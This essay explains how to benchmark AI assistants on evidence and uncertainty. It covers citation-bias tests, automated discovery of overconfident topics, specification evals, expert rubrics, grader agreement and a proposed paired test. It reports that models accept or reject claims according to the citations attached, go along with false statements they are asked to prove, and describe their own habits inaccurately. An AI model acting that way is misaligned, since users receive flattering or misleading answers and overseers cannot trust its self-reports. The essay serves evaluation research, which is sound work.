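An assistant can also go wrong by reacting to the presence of a citation instead of the evidence. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* with AuthorityBench, a set of 110,282 claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They combined true and false claims with real and fabricated citations in equal numbers, which gave 220,564 prompts, and also presented each claim without a citation. They tested seven models, mostly small ones, and used another model, which had the correct labels, to judge whether each answer contained a hallucination.

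Fabricated citations made all seven models do worse on true claims, by between 3 and 22 percentage points. These are the hallucination rates for four of them:

| Model | True claim, no citation | True claim, fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% |

Real citations, meaning citations to publications that exist, also raised the rate in six of the seven models. But in half of the prompts the citation came from a different domain than the claim, so a real medical paper might be cited for a point of law. Some models may have rejected true claims because of this mismatch, though it only justified distrusting the source.

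On false claims, fabricated citations made Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT 5.4 mini and Llama 3.1 8B less likely to hallucinate, as if the citation had prompted a closer look, but made the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini more likely to. Khurana and colleagues write that a fabricated citation on a true claim was the worst combination for every model. Their figures don't quite support this, since Gemma 3 4B and DeepSeek V3.2 made more mistakes on false claims with no citation.

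General knowledge was the most vulnerable domain, where Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated on 77% of true claims that came with a fabricated citation. Law was the least affected, and the increase in hallucinations was often too small to distinguish from chance. On legal claims, DeepSeek V3.2 hallucinated 7% of the time with a legal citation and 36% with one from another domain. Khurana and colleagues suggest that case names and reporter abbreviations make models more careful. They may be right, but each domain's claims came from a different dataset, so the gap between law and general knowledge could partly reflect the kind of question.

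The prestige of the cited journal made no consistent difference, but the wording of the citation did. Starting the prompt with "According to" and the source was among the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models. A developer can use the same method in any field by giving an assistant the same claim with a good citation, an irrelevant one and none. She would have to write the mathematical, historical and literary claims herself, because AuthorityBench has no separate domain for any of those fields.

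### Searching for contested claims without hedges

Nobody can write test questions for every subject on which an assistant might be overconfident. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DISCO, a Google DeepMind method in which one model searches for patterns in another's behaviour. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash looked for subjects on which GPT-4o mini answered contested questions without any hedging. Gemini's instructions gave examples of such questions, including whether seed oils cause inflammation and what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilisations.

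The search worked roughly like this:

1. Gemini proposed a pattern, for example that GPT-4o mini doesn't hedge about the causes of ancient collapses.
2. It wrote 20 new questions to test the pattern, and a program searched the answers for words on a list of hedges.
3. A statistical test checked whether more than 33% of the answers had no hedges.
4. Gemini then tested the same pattern again, up to three times in all, or proposed another, until it had used 600 questions.
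5. A final rule kept only the patterns with enough evidence behind them, so that on average no more than about 10% of those it kept should be false.

The last step deals with false alarms from testing many fields. Each pattern has a running score that works like a bet starting at $1. If the pattern isn't real, the money doesn't grow on average. In one version, a round whose result would happen by chance only 1% of the time multiplies the money by 5, so three such rounds turn $1 into $125.

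How much money a pattern needs to survive depends on how many patterns Gemini tested and how many did well. In the basic form of the rule, if Gemini tested 20 patterns, the best k survive if each has at least 20/(0.1 × k) dollars. A single successful pattern with $125 would fail because it would need $200, but two with $125 each would both survive because they would need only $100 each.

DISCO reported about 12 patterns per search, of which 11.7 held up when the researchers tested each on 100 new questions. Asking GPT-4o mini to describe its own habits produced 7.5 patterns, of which fewer than one held up, which is another reason not to rely on a model's account of itself. An AI investigator that kept a log of its questions and answers reported 7.5 patterns, of which 6.2 held up. A simpler statistical rule did about as well as DISCO on this task, but it doesn't guarantee a low share of false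 findings.

GPT-4o mini is an old model, so the method is more useful than this result. The 33% cut-off also depends on a judgement about how often a good assistant should hedge on contested questions. A count of hedge words doesn't show whether the hedges are in the right place. An assistant could write that the Bronze Age collapse "may surprise modern readers" and then state one disputed cause as fact, and the program would count the answer as hedged. Madras and colleagues offer a good way to find subjects where an assistant may be hedging badly, but someone who knows the subject still has to read the answers.

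### Checking an assistant against its specification

OpenAI tests whether its models follow its whole model specification. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations, each written to test one of 225 important clauses. Each conversation comes with a brief note on what compliance would mean in that case. GPT-5 Thinking uses the specification, conversation and note to grade the model's reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The reply passes if the median grade is 6 or 7.

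| Model | Replies that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each clause is or how often it matters in practice. The difference between the top two models could be due to chance. The grading model also received the highest score, and it may have favoured replies like its own.

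The results are broken down by section of the specification, not by academic discipline. Each clause has fewer than three conversations on average, so splitting them by field would leave almost nothing to measure. To find out whether an assistant is honest about uncertainty in law but not in history, a developer would need many more conversations on that one clause.

The researchers had a good way to check their grading notes. For each conversation, they wrote sample replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the grader, using the note, reached the same verdicts. A disagreement could reveal a mistake in the note, the grader's reading of it, or the human label. A lawyer could do the same with two sample answers to the employee, one that mentions the promised confidential information and one that leaves it out.

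### Rubrics written by experts

Long answers need a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and which mistakes should lose points. It usually takes someone from the field to write one. A Texas employment lawyer would immediately ask whether the employer gave the employee the information it promised, but a general tester probably wouldn't think of it. A rubric for her question might look like this:

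| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Applies Texas law | 1 |
| States that courts enforce reasonable limits | 2 |
| Explains that the promised information matters | 3 |
| Says whether it has checked for recent rulings | 2 |
| Presents the 1994 *Light* decision as current law | −3 |

An answer that said only "it's probably enforceable" would reach a reasonable verdict and score 0 out of 8.

In 2025 Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released PRBench, a collection of such rubrics. It has 1,100 tasks in law and finance and 19,356 criteria, which 182 professionals helped produce. The best models at the time scored only about 37% on the harder legal tasks.

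Experts' time is expensive, so ResearchQA, also from 2025, used models to extract about 21,000 questions and 160,000 rubric criteria in 75 fields from published survey articles. Thirty-one annotators with doctoral-level expertise checked a sample and thought that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer. The best system covered about 75% of the criteria overall, but it fully met fewer than 11% of those that concerned citations. As with the pooled calibration score, a reader who looked only at the average would miss the weakness that matters most here.

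Taking rubrics from surveys is also risky in history, because a survey article records what the field believes at the time, which can be wrong. Under a rubric based on what most American historians wrote about Reconstruction in 1935, W. E. B. Du Bois would have lost points for claims that were correct.

For ExpertQA, which Chaitanya Malaviya and colleagues released in 2023, 484 experts from 32 fields wrote questions from their own work and then judged models' answers. They assessed separately whether each claim was correct, whether the cited source supported it and whether the source was reliable. This separation is useful because each failure needs a different remedy. A true claim with an irrelevant source needs a better citation, while a claim accurately cited to an unreliable blog may itself need to change.

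Peiqi Sui and colleagues built KRISTEVA, a test of close reading, in 2025 from material used in university classes. Its 1,331 multiple-choice questions cover steps such as identifying features of style and connecting them with the wider context. The models they tested scored between 49.7% and 69.7%, and did worse than experienced human readers on 10 of the 11 tasks. Newer models may well do better.

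Multiple choice suits some of these steps better than others. It can test whether an assistant knows which word in a line is a metaphor, but an answer key on whether the ghosts in "The Turn of the Screw" are real would require the examiner to decide which critics are right. To test interpretation, a developer needs to have the assistant write a reading and a critic grade it.

### When the graders disagree

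Two critics may give the same essay different marks, so a benchmark should report how often its graders agree. The raw percentage can flatter them. Suppose two critics each pass 80 of 100 answers and agree on 85. If they had passed answers at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of them. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

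Here it is (0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

A low kappa might mean that the rubric is vague, that a grader was careless, or that the question is open. The developer can find out which by having the graders score different parts of an answer separately. Suppose an assistant argues that the governess imagined the ghosts, and two critics mark its answer from 0 to 4 on each of three questions:

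| | Critic who agrees with Edmund Wilson | Critic who thinks the ghosts are real |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text support the argument? | 3 | 3 |
| Does the answer cover the main readings and the evidence against its own? | 2 | 2 |
| Is the conclusion right? | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 |

The critics agree completely about the evidence and coverage and differ only about the ghosts, although their totals suggest that they can't agree on what makes a good answer. The benchmark should score the assistant on evidence and coverage, and report the scores for the ghosts as a fact about the critics.

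When the answer is known, a test should count whether the assistant's conclusion is correct. An assistant that says a false lemma is true should get no credit for its conclusion, however clearly it writes. When an answer exists but nobody knows it, such as whether Richard III had the princes in the Tower killed, a developer could ask ten historians how likely it is and report the full range of estimates. If they ranged from 60% to 90%, an assistant that said 75% would need no correction, but one that said 99% would have to show evidence that the historians had missed.

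Rubrics should also limit credit for coverage, or an assistant could earn points by listing every view. A rubric on the ghosts in *The Turn of the Screw* should reward both main readings and give nothing for the idea that Miles grows up to be Douglas. A rubric on whether the Holocaust happened should deduct points for presenting denial as a second side.

Many benchmarks use a model as the grader because human graders are slow and expensive. The developer should compare that model's marks with experts' marks in each field. A grader that agrees with lawyers on 95% of answers and with literary critics on 65% would look acceptable on average but would grade literary answers poorly.

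### A paired test

None of these tests isolates the effect of the discipline. If an assistant is more confident in history than in law, the history questions may have been easier. A paired test avoids this problem. The developer first changes only the field label, then changes only the supporting evidence.

Suppose the assistant reads a letter from 1650 saying that a mill burned down that year. The prompt tells it to assume a 50% chance of the fire before reading the letter, and that such a letter is four times as likely to exist if the fire happened as if it didn't. The odds become 4 to 1, so the chance of a fire is 80%. In three versions of the prompt, the user is preparing for a history seminar, a law class, or a course on the letter as literature. The answer should be 80% every time, although the assistant may change its vocabulary, citation format and the side issues it raises.

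The developer then keeps the history label and adds a second letter. By the earlier arithmetic for corroboration, the chance should rise to about 94% if the second letter is independent and equally strong, and stay at 80% if it is merely a copy of the first. Each field needs its own version of this change:

| Field | Change in the support | How the answer should move |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Remove a necessary step from a complete proof | It should stop calling the argument a proof and name the gap |
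| History | Reveal that one letter copied the other | The estimate should fall from 94% to 80% |
| Law | Replace a ruling in force with one that a later court overruled | It should stop relying on the ruling |
| Literary studies | Reveal that the key word was a printer's mistake | It should drop any argument that depends on the word |

Both halves of the test are necessary, as three imaginary assistants show:

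| Assistant | History label, one letter | Law label, one letter | History label, two independent letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| Is swayed by the label | 80% | 60% | 94% |
| Ignores new evidence | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The test needs to vary both the field label and the evidence. If only the label changed, an assistant that ignores new evidence would get full marks. Changing only the evidence would fail to catch an assistant that is swayed by the label.

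The developer should avoid words such as "proved" in the questions, because their meaning changes with the label. She can instead ask, "How likely is it that the mill burned down?" She should keep the stakes the same across versions and use invented or obscure cases so that the assistant can't answer from memory. She should also include both labels that fit the claim naturally and labels that are irrelevant to it, in case the assistant reacts only to odd combinations.

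Models can give different answers to an identical prompt, so the developer has to measure that variation too. Suppose the assistant's stated confidence has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across repeated attempts. The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and the average difference over 32 pairs in a field has a standard error of 2.5 points. She could expect to detect a label that changed the assistant's confidence by 10 points, but might miss one that changed it by 3.

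None of the benchmarks above runs the full test, and it isn't clear whether anyone has. AuthorityBench keeps a claim fixed and changes the citation, but it doesn't put the same claim and evidence under different field labels. The BrokenMath test described earlier came closer to testing the effect of labels, because a small model often went along with either a false statement or its opposite, depending on which one it was asked to prove. A first run of the paired test would take 384 prompts, fewer than OpenAI uses to test its specification. That would cover 32 cases in each of our four fields, with an original, a relabelled version and a version with different support for each case.
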